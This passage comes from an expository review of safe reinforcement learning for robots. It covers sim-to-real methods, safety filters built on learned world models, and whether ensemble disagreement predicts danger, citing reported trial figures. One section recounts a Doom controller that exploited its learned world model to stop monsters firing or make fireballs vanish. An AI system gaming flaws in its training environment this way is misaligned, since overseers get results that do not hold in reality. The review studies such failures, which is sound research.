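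γL_C/(1 − γ) × max_ξ D_W(p_ξ, p⋆).

D_W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions over the next state in simulation and in reality. Unlike total variation, it depends on how far apart the states are. L_C limits how sharply the future cost can change between nearby states, and the maximum selects the randomised simulator that is furthest from reality.

The proof uses a version of the simulation lemma, under which the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus the average of this penalty along the policy's path. If that sum stays within d, so does the real cost.

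The difficulty is that nobody can calculate this penalty without data from the real robot, because both L_C and the distance to reality are unknown. SPiDR therefore uses λv, which depends only on simulators. A second theorem connects the two. With high probability, the largest distance to reality is at most

C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

The number ε limits how far the real dynamics can be from the average of the randomised simulators, and the C terms are constants, apart from slowly growing logarithms of n. Running more simulators shrinks the last two terms but leaves C₂ε unchanged. The cost that SPiDR adds in training is proportional to v alone, so it includes no separate term for ε. If the simulators all make similar wrong predictions, v can be small while the real error is large.

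The theorem measures ε by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if something can happen in reality that has zero probability in every simulator. The guarantee would therefore not cover a skid that no training simulator can produce. The race car's training simulator had no tyre forces, so SPiDR's success on the real car is better evidence for the method than the theorem is. In their conference slides, As and colleagues call the differences between simulators "a good heuristic".

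They also checked in six simulated tasks whether the penalty was large enough to cover the difference in cost between the training and test simulators. It was large enough in all six, but only barely for a walking humanoid.

### Choosing the weight on the real robot

The weight λ controls how cautious SPiDR is, and As and colleagues used the real robots to choose it. They first estimated the typical size of v in simulation and picked a range of weights that would make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then deployed a policy trained with the largest weight and tried smaller ones until the real cost came close to the budget. On the car, they tested weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and the policy trained with a weight of 45 met the constraint while still reaching the goal.

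As and colleagues argue that the method still works without practice on the real robot, because the first deployment is safe if the initial weight is large enough, and later trials only improve performance. But an engineer has to judge how large the weight must be from experience of the simulator's accuracy. If the engineer badly underestimates the simulator's error, even the first deployment could be unsafe.

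Reducing the weight also deliberately removes the safety margin. A weight chosen for its results in five or ten trials may have done well partly by chance (the winner's curse), so it needs to be tested again in new trials.

### Tests between simulators

Hardware trials are slow, so researchers also train in one simulator and test in another. These tests can't show what will happen on a real robot, but they allow many more runs and let researchers control how the two environments differ.

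As and colleagues ran six such tasks, with changes in the test simulator that the policy had not seen in training. For a running four-legged robot, for instance, they changed the floor friction and the torso's density, which had been fixed in training. Policies trained with domain randomisation or in a single simulator broke the constraint in all six tasks, while SPiDR met it in all six. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks from one standard benchmark, but only SPiDR met the constraint on the race car, where the training simulator left out some of the physics. SPiDR also met the constraint on a cart and pole when the policy's only input was small greyscale images.

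Another group has since tested SPiDR with a less clear result. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, used two simulated tasks. In PointGoal2, an agent moves to a target while avoiding hazards, with a budget of 10. In the other, a self-driving car follows a vehicle with a human driver, with a budget of 20. They tested each method in 64 new simulated environments and obtained these average costs:

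| Method | PointGoal2, training | PointGoal2, new environments | Driving, training | Driving, new environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator | 9.70 | 29.62 | 19.27 | 30.98 |
| Domain randomisation | 9.63 | 35.92 | 15.38 | 21.58 |
| SPiDR | 9.95 | 11.20 | 15.55 | 18.53 |
| Han and Feng's method | 9.46 | 8.86 | 14.00 | 16.80 |

SPiDR removed most of domain randomisation's overrun in PointGoal2 but still went slightly over budget, by 1.20. That excess is smaller than the reported spread of 1.65, so it may be due to chance. SPiDR also earned only about half as much reward there as domain randomisation, and Han and Feng observed that its agent sometimes avoided costs by stopping completely. In their own tests, As and colleagues had found a much smaller loss of reward.

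Han and Feng compared SPiDR with their own method, and they trained all the policies with a different algorithm from the ones As and colleagues used. Their method also has an advantage over SPiDR because it collects data after deployment to identify what kind of environment it is in, and acts more cautiously until it has enough data.

### When the robot can learn from real trials

The best-documented case of safe transfer in which the robot also learned from real trials is *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022). In a hockey-like task, a Kuka robot arm hit a puck across a whiteboard towards a target 10 centimetres from a safety boundary that the puck was not allowed to cross. The arm was not given the friction between the puck and the board.

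A small error in friction is enough to break this constraint. The distance a puck slides is inversely proportional to the friction coefficient. If the simulator uses a coefficient of 0.50 and the real value is 0.45, a shot meant to travel one metre goes about 11 centimetres too far and crosses the boundary.

Kaushik and colleagues first built a large collection of shots in simulation, covering as many target positions as possible. They tried each shot under several friction values between 0.4 and 0.7 and kept its lowest safety score. This is stricter than averaging, because one dangerous friction value is enough to give a shot a low score.

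The arm then took 15 real shots in each run. After every shot, SafeAPT compared the result with the simulated score and updated a statistical model of how real scores differ from simulated ones. The model predicted a safety score for each possible next shot and estimated the uncertainty of that prediction. The arm could take a shot only if its predicted score, minus a multiple of the uncertainty, was above the safety limit.

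SafeAPT had no violations in eight runs, or 120 real shots. When Kaushik and colleagues removed the correction and relied on the simulated safety scores, the arm broke the limit an average of 4.4 times per run, or in nearly 30 percent of its shots. Those scores came from testing each shot under many friction values and keeping the worst result, which was not enough to keep the real arm within the limit. Varying the friction in simulation still helped, since a version that learned the correction but had trained with only one friction value averaged 3.0 violations per run.

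The SafeAPT and SPiDR experiments test different things, because SafeAPT needs real trials and improves with more of them. SafeAPT suits tasks in which the robot can start with a clearly safe attempt and approach the limit gradually. Yu and colleagues' method allows at most two unsafe trials during adaptation, while it searches for the right balance between a policy that keeps the robot upright and one that performs the task. It starts with the first policy and gradually shifts control to the second. They tested it only on simulated robots.

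Another approach is to add a stage between the simulator and the real world. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, which Hsu and colleagues published in 2023, fine-tunes the policy in a more accurate simulator and uses a shield, a kind of safety filter. It achieved strong results on real robots, according to As and colleagues, but they note that the additional simulator takes a lot of resources to run.

Legged robots provide many examples of successful transfer, but fewer measurements of safety. Lee and colleagues (2023) and Kim and colleagues (2024) trained walking robots using domain randomisation and constraints. According to As and colleagues, these constraints mainly shaped the style of the robot's walk, and the researchers checked in simulation whether the policies met them. If a real robot walks well after such training, the skill has transferred, but without a count of violations on the real robot,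 there is little evidence about whether the constraints hold.

### How much a few safe trials can show

Small numbers of trials are much better at revealing frequent failures than at ruling out rare ones. A robot with a 26 percent chance of failing each trial will still complete ten trials without a failure about 5 percent of the time. Ten safe trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The upper limit is 45 percent after five safe trials and 2.5 percent after the 120 hockey shots. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials with no failures.

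The evidence from As and colleagues may include more than five trials on the car and ten on the Go1, because their project page describes several runs for each of five separately trained policies. If every policy had the full five or ten trials, each method had 25 runs on the car and 50 on the Go1. Even with no failures, that many runs would not rule out failure rates of about 11 percent on the car and 6 percent on the Go1.

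The SPiDR experiments measure average cost, which a few runs can estimate well if every run costs about the same. That makes the large overruns from domain randomisation convincing. Showing that a policy stays within budget is harder, because a rare run with a very high cost can raise the average. Suppose the budget is 20 and a walking robot normally has a cost of 10, but in one run out of 50 a joint stays near its limit for 1,000 steps, giving a cost of 1,000. The true average cost is then about 30, but ten trials would miss the problem 82 percent of the time.

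The hockey experiment illustrates how a test can miss such failures. SafeAPT had no violations on the real arm, but it broke the limit once in 300 shots in the simulated version of the task. If the real rate were the same, there would be a 67 percent chance of seeing no violations in 120 shots.

These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. In the SPiDR experiments, the car always started from roughly the same place, with the goal and obstacles in fixed positions, and every Go1 policy received the same sequences of commands. Thousands more such trials would give a precise failure rate for that room and those commands, but they would not show how the robot behaves on a wet floor or with a worn joint.

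## Do constraints met in a learned world model hold outside it?

A world model learns from recorded data, so it can cover events that are hard to program, such as sweets spilling out of a bag. But its predictions are unreliable for situations missing from the recordings. If a danger is missing from the recordings, a policy can meet its safety limit in the model only because the model lacks that danger.

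### How a policy trains in imagination

Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *FOSP*, use a typical design, which adds cost predictions to a popular world model called DreamerV3. Training starts from a recorded camera image. An encoder compresses the image into a latent state z, a list of numbers that should keep whatever matters for predicting the future. The policy chooses an action a from z, and a transition model predicts the next latent state:

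ẑₜ₊₁ ~ p_θ( · | ẑₜ, aₜ).

Other networks predict the reward and cost of each imagined state. The policy chooses its next action from ẑₜ₊₁, and the loop continues for a fixed number of steps. A value network estimates the reward and cost that would follow the last step. The training algorithm adds up the rewards and the costs, then changes the policy to raise predicted reward and keep predicted cost within the budget.

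Many methods enforce the budget with a multiplier η. The policy maximises reward minus η times cost. After each batch of rollouts, η rises if the average predicted cost was over budget and falls if it was under. If the model underestimates cost, η can fall too far and let the policy exceed the budget in reality.

Errors can enter at any stage. The encoder may discard an image feature that doesn't help predict reward, even if that feature determines which action is safe. *Towards Safe World Models* gives the hypothetical case of a robot approaching an obstacle that is hidden from view. If the latent state no longer contains the obstacle's location, the transition model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it. Even with a correct latent state, the transition model can predict the wrong movement, or the cost network can fail to recognise a collision.

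In an imagined rollout, an error in one step carries into the next because no new camera image arrives to correct it. Suppose a model misplaces a robot's hand by 1 millimetre per step, and each step magnifies the existing error by 10 percent. A test that starts every prediction from a real image would measure an error of 1 millimetre. In an imagined rollout, the error would be about 16 millimetres after 10 steps and 98 millimetres after 25, enough for the real hand to hit an obstacle that the model predicted it would miss.

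*SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies in a world model that generates video eight control steps at a time, with each block starting from the last frames of the one before. The world model is trained on clean recordings, but in a rollout it continues from its own flawed frames. To help it handle these flaws, the developers occasionally froze the input frames during training. They still list the build-up of errors over long rollouts as a limitation.

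The most common remedy is to keep rollouts short, but a short rollout can miss harm that occurs after it ends. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) have their agent plan only three steps ahead. They calculate that if each plan may include one unit of cost, a 200-step run could accumulate about 70 violations even if every plan met its limit. Adding a value network's estimate of later cost helps only when that estimate is accurate, which it isn't early in training.

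### The game in which monsters stopped firing

The best-known failure of training in imagination comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The agent plays a scene from the video game Doom in which it must dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, so the task consists entirely of staying safe. An average score above 750 counts as solving it.

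Ha and Schmidhuber recorded an agent moving at random, trained a world model on the recordings, and then trained a small controller entirely inside the model. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters in the model from firing any fireballs. It could also make fireballs disappear as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that nothing in the real game works like this.

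Their remedy was to make the model less predictable. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to several possible next states and picks one at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks a likely outcome, and at a high one it picks unlikely outcomes more often. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each of them in the model and in the actual game:

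| Temperature τ | Score in the model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost to the end of every run in the model but did no better in the game than random play, which scores about 210. The monsters in this version of the model never fired, whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn from. This failure differs from the fireball trick, where the model contained the danger but the controller learned to switch it off.

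At τ = 1.15, the controller scored higher in the game than in the model. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), suggests that an agent that can survive in a noisy, uncertain model will do well in the cleaner game. But too much noise hurts performance, which dropped at τ = 1.30.

Scores in the learned model were no help in choosing the temperature τ. They fell steadily as τ rose, so choosing the highest score would have selected the controller that did worst in the actual game. Finding the best controller required testing in that game, where being hit by a fireball does no physical harm. With a physical robot, the same search would mean deploying the controllers that fail. The game is also software, so the experiment measured the gap between a learned model and the program it imitates, but not any gap between a program and the physical world.

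### Filters that look for a way out

World models can also supply the predictions for a safety filter. A conventional filter needs a formula for what counts as unsafe, which is easy to write for a minimum distance from a wall but hard to write for a spill. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the formula with a classifier trained on labelled camera images. The classifier gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the state looks safe and negative if the failure has happened.

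Checking the current margin isn't enough. If a robot yanks up the bottom of an open bag of sweets, they will spill whatever it does next, but for a moment they are all still inside. The filter therefore computes a safety value

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) },

where z′ is the next latent state that the model predicts for action a. V is the worst margin the robot will meet if it takes the safest available actions from now on. A negative value means that the model contains no way to avoid failure.

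Suppose the bag is upright, with a margin of 0.8. If the robot lifts it slowly, the margin never falls below 0.5. The value before lifting is therefore 0.5, because the robot can still choose the slow lift. If it yanks the bag instead, the margin is 0.6 a moment later but then drops to −0.4 whatever the robot does, so the value just after the yank is already −0.4, although nothing has spilled yet. When a person or a policy proposes the yank, the filter checks the value of the predicted next state and replaces the yank with the action that has the highest value.

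The safety value records only the worst moment of a run, unlike a cost budget. Computing it exactly is impractical for latent states with hundreds of numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts. They start each rollout from a recorded image and stop it after 25 steps, before it drifts too far from the data.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real Franka robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. It corrected a human operator's motions when they would have caused a spill, and otherwise let the operator move freely. But the researchers stress that even an exact solution would offer assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier, since the robot would avoid failure as well as it could in its own representation of the world.

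### A hazard missing from the data

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a simple example of how a learned world model can go wrong. A simulated car moves at constant speed and has to steer around two forbidden regions, a circle and a rectangle. The world model's training data contains no runs in which the car enters the rectangle. When an imagined sequence of actions takes the car there, the model predicts that it will jump out of the rectangle to a safe position. A filter that relies on this prediction will classify driving into the rectangle as safe.

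The car jumps because the model tends to generate states that resemble its training data, even after an unfamiliar action. The predicted state looks normal, so inspecting it won't reveal the problem. Seo and colleagues confirmed this in a related test in which the data contained no failures. A filter that checked only whether predicted states resembled the training data had 78 percent accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe positions. A filter that checked the whole transition, including the action, had 94 percent accuracy.

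Their method, UNISafe, checks transitions with a set of five or ten small networks. Each network trains on the same data from different random starting weights and predicts the next latent state. They tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce. UNISafe measures their disagreement u, leaving out the part that comes from ordinary randomness in the environment, and combines it with the classifier's margin:

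ℓ̃ = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }.

Here ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. If disagreement exceeds ε, the margin is negative and the transition counts as a failure, even if the predicted state looks safe. The filter then computes the safety value as before, so it steers away from unfamiliar states while it can still avoid them.

Seo and colleagues set ε using recorded runs held out of training. For the car, they chose ε so that in at least 95 percent of new runs from the same source, at least 95 percent of steps would fall below it. This limits false alarms but not missed hazards, because the networks can agree on a wrong prediction.

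In another test, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle. The data came from 1,000 expert runs that stayed clear of danger and 50 random runs, some of which hit the obstacle. The plain filter classified 30 percent of unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe 5 percent. From 181 difficult starting positions, with the car pointing towards the obstacle, the plain filter avoided a collision 63 percent of the time and UNISafe 82 percent. Over roughly 10,000 starting positions of all kinds, the plain filter succeeded 98 percent of the time and UNISafe 97 percent, so a test that didn't single out difficult positions would have missed the difference.

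Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of dangerous data. With no random runs, the plain filter's average accuracy on safe and unsafe states was 50 percent, no better than chance, while UNISafe's was 84 percent. With 500 random runs, both reached 97 percent, so the plain filter's weakness in this task came mostly from a lack of examples. Unlike in simulation, collecting those examples with a real car would mean causing accidents.

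### From simulated blocks to a real tower

Seo and colleagues next tested UNISafe in a physics simulator on a task with three stacked blocks. A robot arm had to remove the middle block so that the top one came to rest on the bottom one. The filter and its world model learned from 3,000 recorded runs, and each version faced 1,000 random starting conditions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
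|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but replaced more than a third of the robot's actions, and more attempts ran out of time. Reducing failures can easily leave too many attempts unfinished. When Seo and colleagues used a cruder measure of disagreement that included ordinary randomness, failures fell slightly further, to 18 percent, but 28 percent of attempts went unfinished and safe successes dropped to 54 percent, fewer than with no filter.

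The plain filter raised the failure rate from 44 to 51 percent for a different policy, which had learned by imitating 200 safe demonstrations. UNISafe reduced the rate to 15 percent but left 28 percent of attempts unfinished. The world model was trained on the first policy's runs, so the imitating policy probably led the robot into states that the model predicted poorly. In a harder version of the task, Seo and colleagues observed that the plain filter detected danger too late and then proposed abrupt, unsafe movements.

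These tests use the simulator in place of the real world. The same simulator produced the recordings, so the results show how well the filters work when the learned model makes errors, but not how real blocks differ from simulated ones.

The hardware test used the game Jenga, in which a player pulls a block from a tower without toppling it. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 720 runs of a real Franka arm, 90 of them failures, without using a physics simulator. They then took 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse and replayed them through each filter. The tower collapsed in 41 of the 50 replays with the plain filter and in 4 with UNISafe. The plain filter rated too many actions as safe, so they had already given it a more cautious threshold for this test.

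That difference is far too large to be chance, although with 50 replays UNISafe's true collapse rate could be as high as about 19 percent. Every replayed sequence had already toppled the tower, so the test measured how often a filter rescues a bad attempt, not how often the tower would fall in normal play or how often the robot would complete its move. The blocks were also arranged as in training, apart from small shifts. In demonstrations with very different scenes, the system stopped the robot and waited for a person, because even its backup action led to high disagreement.

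### Training under a budget with fresh data

SafeDreamer (Huang et al., 2023) builds the cost limit into the policy's training in imagination instead of adding a filter, and can also use the world model to plan. It keeps collecting new runs from the environment during training, and these can correct errors in the model that the policy has started to exploit.

The environment is usually Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots travel to a goal past hazards. The final costs therefore come from a simulator that is separate from the learned model, not from a physical robot. When Latyshev and colleagues ran SafeDreamer on seven of these tasks, its average cost per run was zero on four, 0.3 on one, and 7.3 and 10.3 on the other two. A similar method without a cost limit had costs between 34 and 179.

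On the four tasks where SafeDreamer's cost was zero, it earned less than 40 percent of the reward of Latyshev and colleagues' own method, which kept costs between 0.3 and 4.8. It failed to learn two of those tasks at all. A robot that hardly moves will rarely hit anything, so the zero costs are weak evidence that the world model predicted hazards correctly. The comparison may also put SafeDreamer at a disadvantage, because it used distance readings, and SafeDreamer's developers had worked mainly with camera images.

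Cao and colleagues measured how much fresh data reduces cost. They first trained policies on a fixed set of recordings, so no new experience could correct the world model, and then continued training them in the simulator. On five image-based tasks, they compared SafeDreamer with their own method, FOSP, which aims for states with zero expected future cost. After training on recordings alone, average cost per run was 7.8 for SafeDreamer and 7.6 for FOSP. After another half a million steps in the simulator, it had fallen to 1.0 and 0.5. DreamerV3, which ignores cost, averaged 171.

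Most of the safety therefore carried over from a fixed model to the simulator, but the remaining safety cost was many times what the policies later achieved. Errors in the model may not explain all of that difference, since further training also gives the policy more time to improve.

Surprisingly, policies trained mostly on safe recordings became too aggressive and often broke the constraint, while those trained mostly on unsafe ones became too cautious. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the world model, which can't predict costs well if it has seen too few safe or unsafe examples. If the recordings show only careful behaviour, the model never learns what an accident looks like, and a policy trained in it can become reckless.

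They also tested FOSP on a real Franka arm, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles. Training used recordings from the robot itself, and people judged each collision, so the violation rates come from hardware. The three test tasks included obstacles and targets that were missing from the recordings. Over 20 trials per task, the arm broke the constraint in 50, 50 and 60 percent of trials before practising on the new task, and in 20, 30 and 20 percent afterwards. Success rates rose from 20–40 percent to 50–65 percent.

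Cao and colleagues conclude that FOSP can finish these tasks safely. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but 14 violations in 60 trials is a high rate for a robot working near people or fragile objects. The near-zero costs in the simulator did not predict this rate. The simulated and real results aren't directly comparable, though, because the researchers deliberately chose different kinds of hazard from those in the recordings for the real tasks, while the simulated tasks mostly used the same kinds.

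### A budget met in imagination

*SafeDojo* is unusual in reporting results from a world model, a simulator and a robot. It trains vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The world model is a video generator fine-tuned on 1,500 simulated runs for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions. A small network predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step.

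The cost of an imagined run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. The selected policy had a predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget. The paper states that this does not establish that the constraint holds in deployment.

Even in a perfect world model, a policy could meet this budget and hit an obstacle in every run. A run with one step of certain contact and no other risk would have a cost of 1/16, or about 0.06. Three such steps would bring the cost to about 0.19, which is still within budget.

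In the simulator, the policy hit obstacles fairly often. It made contact in 28 percent of runs on the bowl-moving task that the developers used to tune the method. Across all 16 tasks with the training layout of obstacles, it made contact in 27 percent of runs, down from 36 percent before training in imagination. Training under the budget made the policy safer, but the imagined cost was a poor estimate of the collision rate.

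On held-out data from the group of tasks that includes the bowl-moving one, the contact network gave a step with contact a higher probability than a step without contact about 97 percent of the time. This tests how well the network ranks steps from existing runs, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities are too low, or how accurate they remain once training has changed the policy to reduce them.

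The robot results are better. The developers adapted each policy with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, then ran 10 trials on each of five tasks with an obstacle in the robot's path. All collision examples had come from simulation. SafeDojo's policy completed 38 of the 50 trials and touched the obstacle in three of them. With so few trials, the true share of completed runs with contact could be as high as 21 percent. The published success rates don't show how many of the 12 failed attempts involved a collision.

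The same trials included WoVR, which trains in a world model for task success alone. Its policy completed 33 of the 50 trials, nearly as many as SafeDojo's, but touched the obstacle in 22 of them.

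## Can a model's uncertainty show where its safety predictions will fail?

Many methods for making learned models safer assume that when several models disagree about what an action will do, their predictions are unreliable and the agent should avoid that action. SPiDR, which kept two real robots within their safety limits, adds a penalty wherever its simulators disagree. UNISafe, which prevented most of the collapses in the Jenga replays, treats strong disagreement between networks as a failure.

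This works only if disagreement shows where predictions are wrong and those places are the dangerous ones. Researchers have found cases where each condition fails.

### Missing knowledge and randomness

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data or a better model can reduce it. More data cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment.

Suppose five networks predict how far a puck will slide, and each gives an average distance and a variance. If all five predict 1.0 metre with a variance of 0.01, they agree that the distance varies randomly by about 10 centimetres. If they predict 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres, each with a variance of only 0.0001, then each prediction is precise but most of them must be wrong. The usual calculation separates the two cases:

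total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of their average predictions.

The first term estimates randomness and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. The terms are 0.01 and 0 in the first case, and 0.0001 and 0.08 in the second. More data about the puck would reduce the uncertainty only in the second case.

### Two methods from 2020

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, used uncertainty to train policies from recorded data alone. Their method replaces the reward r in imagined rollouts with

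r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ is a weight. They prove a guarantee much like SPiDR's: if u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy scores at least as well in reality as in the penalised model.

The true error is unknown, so the working version of MOPO estimates it. Each network in a group predicts the next state and a standard deviation, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. Yu, Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees". It depends on how random each network predicts the outcome to be, not on whether the networks disagree. When Seo and colleagues tried this measure on their simulated car, using recordings without failures, it classified safe and unsafe positions with an average accuracy of 83 percent, compared with 94 percent for their own measure.

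*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard limit instead of a gradual penalty. It marks a state and action as unknown if the networks disagree too much. In an imagined rollout, an unknown action sends the agent to an artificial "HALT" state, where it stays and receives a large penalty at every step. MOReL's guarantee requires the model to be accurate for every state and action marked as known, and measuring disagreement alone can't establish that.

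Both methods worked well on simulated benchmarks. In one of MOPO's tests, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, but the recordings showed it running only straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 14 for a similar method without the penalty. These scores measure reward, so they show that the penalty can limit model exploitation but not that it prevents accidents.

### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

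Seo and colleagues set UNISafe's threshold from held-out runs by a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

Suppose an engineer has 99 such runs. For each run, the engineer finds the level of disagreement that 95 percent of its steps stay below, then sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these 99 levels. If the next run comes from the same source, its level is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 levels, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being no higher than the threshold. With N runs and an allowed failure rate of α, the threshold is the level in position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

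The guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar data, because the calculation uses no dangerous or unfamiliar examples. If the engineer replaced disagreement with random numbers, calibration would still produce a threshold that familiar runs rarely exceed, but the alarm would sound just as rarely in front of a cliff.

Measuring how well a threshold detects danger requires a separate test. Seo and colleagues could run one because they knew the simulated car's true dynamics. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly flagged 95 percent of unsafe positions and wrongly flagged 7 percent of safe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, it flagged only 43 percent of unsafe positions. Lowering it by 0.3 increased the share of safe positions wrongly flagged to 15 percent and barely improved detection.

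### A penalty that didn't prevent collisions

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty can warn of collisions. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, and hitting an obstacle ended the episode. The robot's laser scanner measured distances up to 5 metres, so it could detect nearby obstacles but couldn't directly measure how they were moving.

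At each step, the planner considered 50 sequences of ten actions and used a world model to predict where each would lead. It then took the first action of the sequence with the lowest cost:

distance to the goal at the end + λ × risk,

plus a small charge for large actions. Wang kept the planner and the world model fixed and compared four measures of risk. One was disagreement between predictions along the path. Two others used the obstacles' currently observed positions to calculate the smallest distance to an obstacle and the time until the robot would come within 0.4 metres of one. The fourth was a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps, with labels for whether a collision followed.

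Each setting had 200 episodes, with the same starting positions, goals and obstacle layouts. The percentages of episodes that ended in a collision were:

| Measure of risk | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Predictor trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Minimum distance to obstacles | 26% | 4% | 1% |

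Penalising uncertainty raised collisions from 52 to 68. Each collision rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and Wang reports no separate significance test for the increase, so it could be partly due to chance. The gap between 34 percent with the uncertainty penalty and 14 percent with the trained predictor is much too large to be due to chance.

The comparison puts uncertainty at a disadvantage because, with λ = 0, nothing in the planner's cost discourages collisions with obstacles. Any term that includes the obstacles' positions should therefore help a lot. The uncertainty penalty was the only thing steering the planner away from obstacles, whereas UNISafe combines uncertainty with a classifier for known failures. Wang's result shows that uncertainty can't replace a measure of danger, but it doesn't test whether uncertainty would be useful alongside one.

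More accurate predictions didn't make the robot much safer either. Wang increased the training data for one type of world model from 25 episodes to 400. The average squared prediction error fell by 70 percent, but the collision rate fell only from 16 to 14 percent.

### Certain about a dangerous place

Wang explains the failure by comparing uncertainty with closeness to obstacles in about 50,000 states. The correlation was only 0.108, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.04 in open space, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. The networks' predictions often differed in open areas with little training data, where a wrong prediction did no harm. They could be very similar near an obstacle that the robot had already detected.

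A small example shows how a penalty can then make things worse. Suppose a robot can choose between two paths:

- **Past a trolley:** the path ends 2.0 metres from the goal, with an uncertainty of 0.01 and a 30 percent chance of a collision.
- **Across an open floor:** the path ends 1.8 metres from the goal, with an uncertainty of 0.2 and a 1 percent chance of a collision.

With no penalty, the robot chooses the open floor because it ends closer to the goal. With λ = 5, the totals the robot minimizes are 2.0 + 5 × 0.01 = 2.05 for the path past the trolley and 1.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.8 for the open floor. The robot now chooses the more dangerous path because its outcome is easier to predict in most respects.

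Wang proposes checking any risk signal against recorded outcomes before using it. The engineer measures the signal's correlation with the outcome on labelled data not used to build the signal, and rejects the signal if the correlation is below 0.3. For outcomes such as collisions, the engineer can instead calculate how often the signal is higher for a random step with a collision than for one without, and reject anything below 65 percent. Uncertainty scored 60 percent, the trained predictor 97 percent, and minimum distance 100 percent, as expected, since the simulator defines a collision by distance. If a signal passes, Wang recommends giving it the smallest weight that meets the safety target and continuing to compare it with real outcomes.

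The check would have caught the problem in Wang's arena, but it needs examples of accidents. It can't show whether a signal will detect a hazard that never occurs in the data, and detecting such hazards is the main reason for using uncertainty in UNISafe. A trained predictor has the same limitation. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a collision predictor for a driving planner by staging crashes in simulation, using partly trained drivers and deliberate disturbances. This avoids real crashes, but the predictor depends on how realistic the simulated ones are.

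### When every model makes the same mistake

The networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. Suppose five networks have learned from recordings of a robot braking on a dry floor. They predict stopping distances of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 metres. On a wet floor with half the friction, the robot takes 2 metres to stop. The predictions are within 4 centimetres of each other but about a metre too short. Training another hundred networks on the same recordings would only produce more predictions close to 1 metre.

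In statistical terms, expected squared error is the sum of three parts:

randomness + bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the networks' predictions, and variance is their spread around that average. In the braking example, bias² is 1 and variance is 0.0002. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that common measures of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they leave out bias. In their example, a group of networks failed to learn a complicated curve from data with almost no noise. The networks made similar predictions, so estimated epistemic uncertainty was low, and much of the error was wrongly counted as noise.

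In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) measured the effect of a shared error in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Three networks predicted the next state from camera images. Khan and Šiljak ran 200 pairs of rollouts that were identical until the floor became slippery in one of each pair. The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times normal, while disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times normal. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of normal runs went off in only 2 percent of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the block's movement, raised disagreement to 1.13 times normal.

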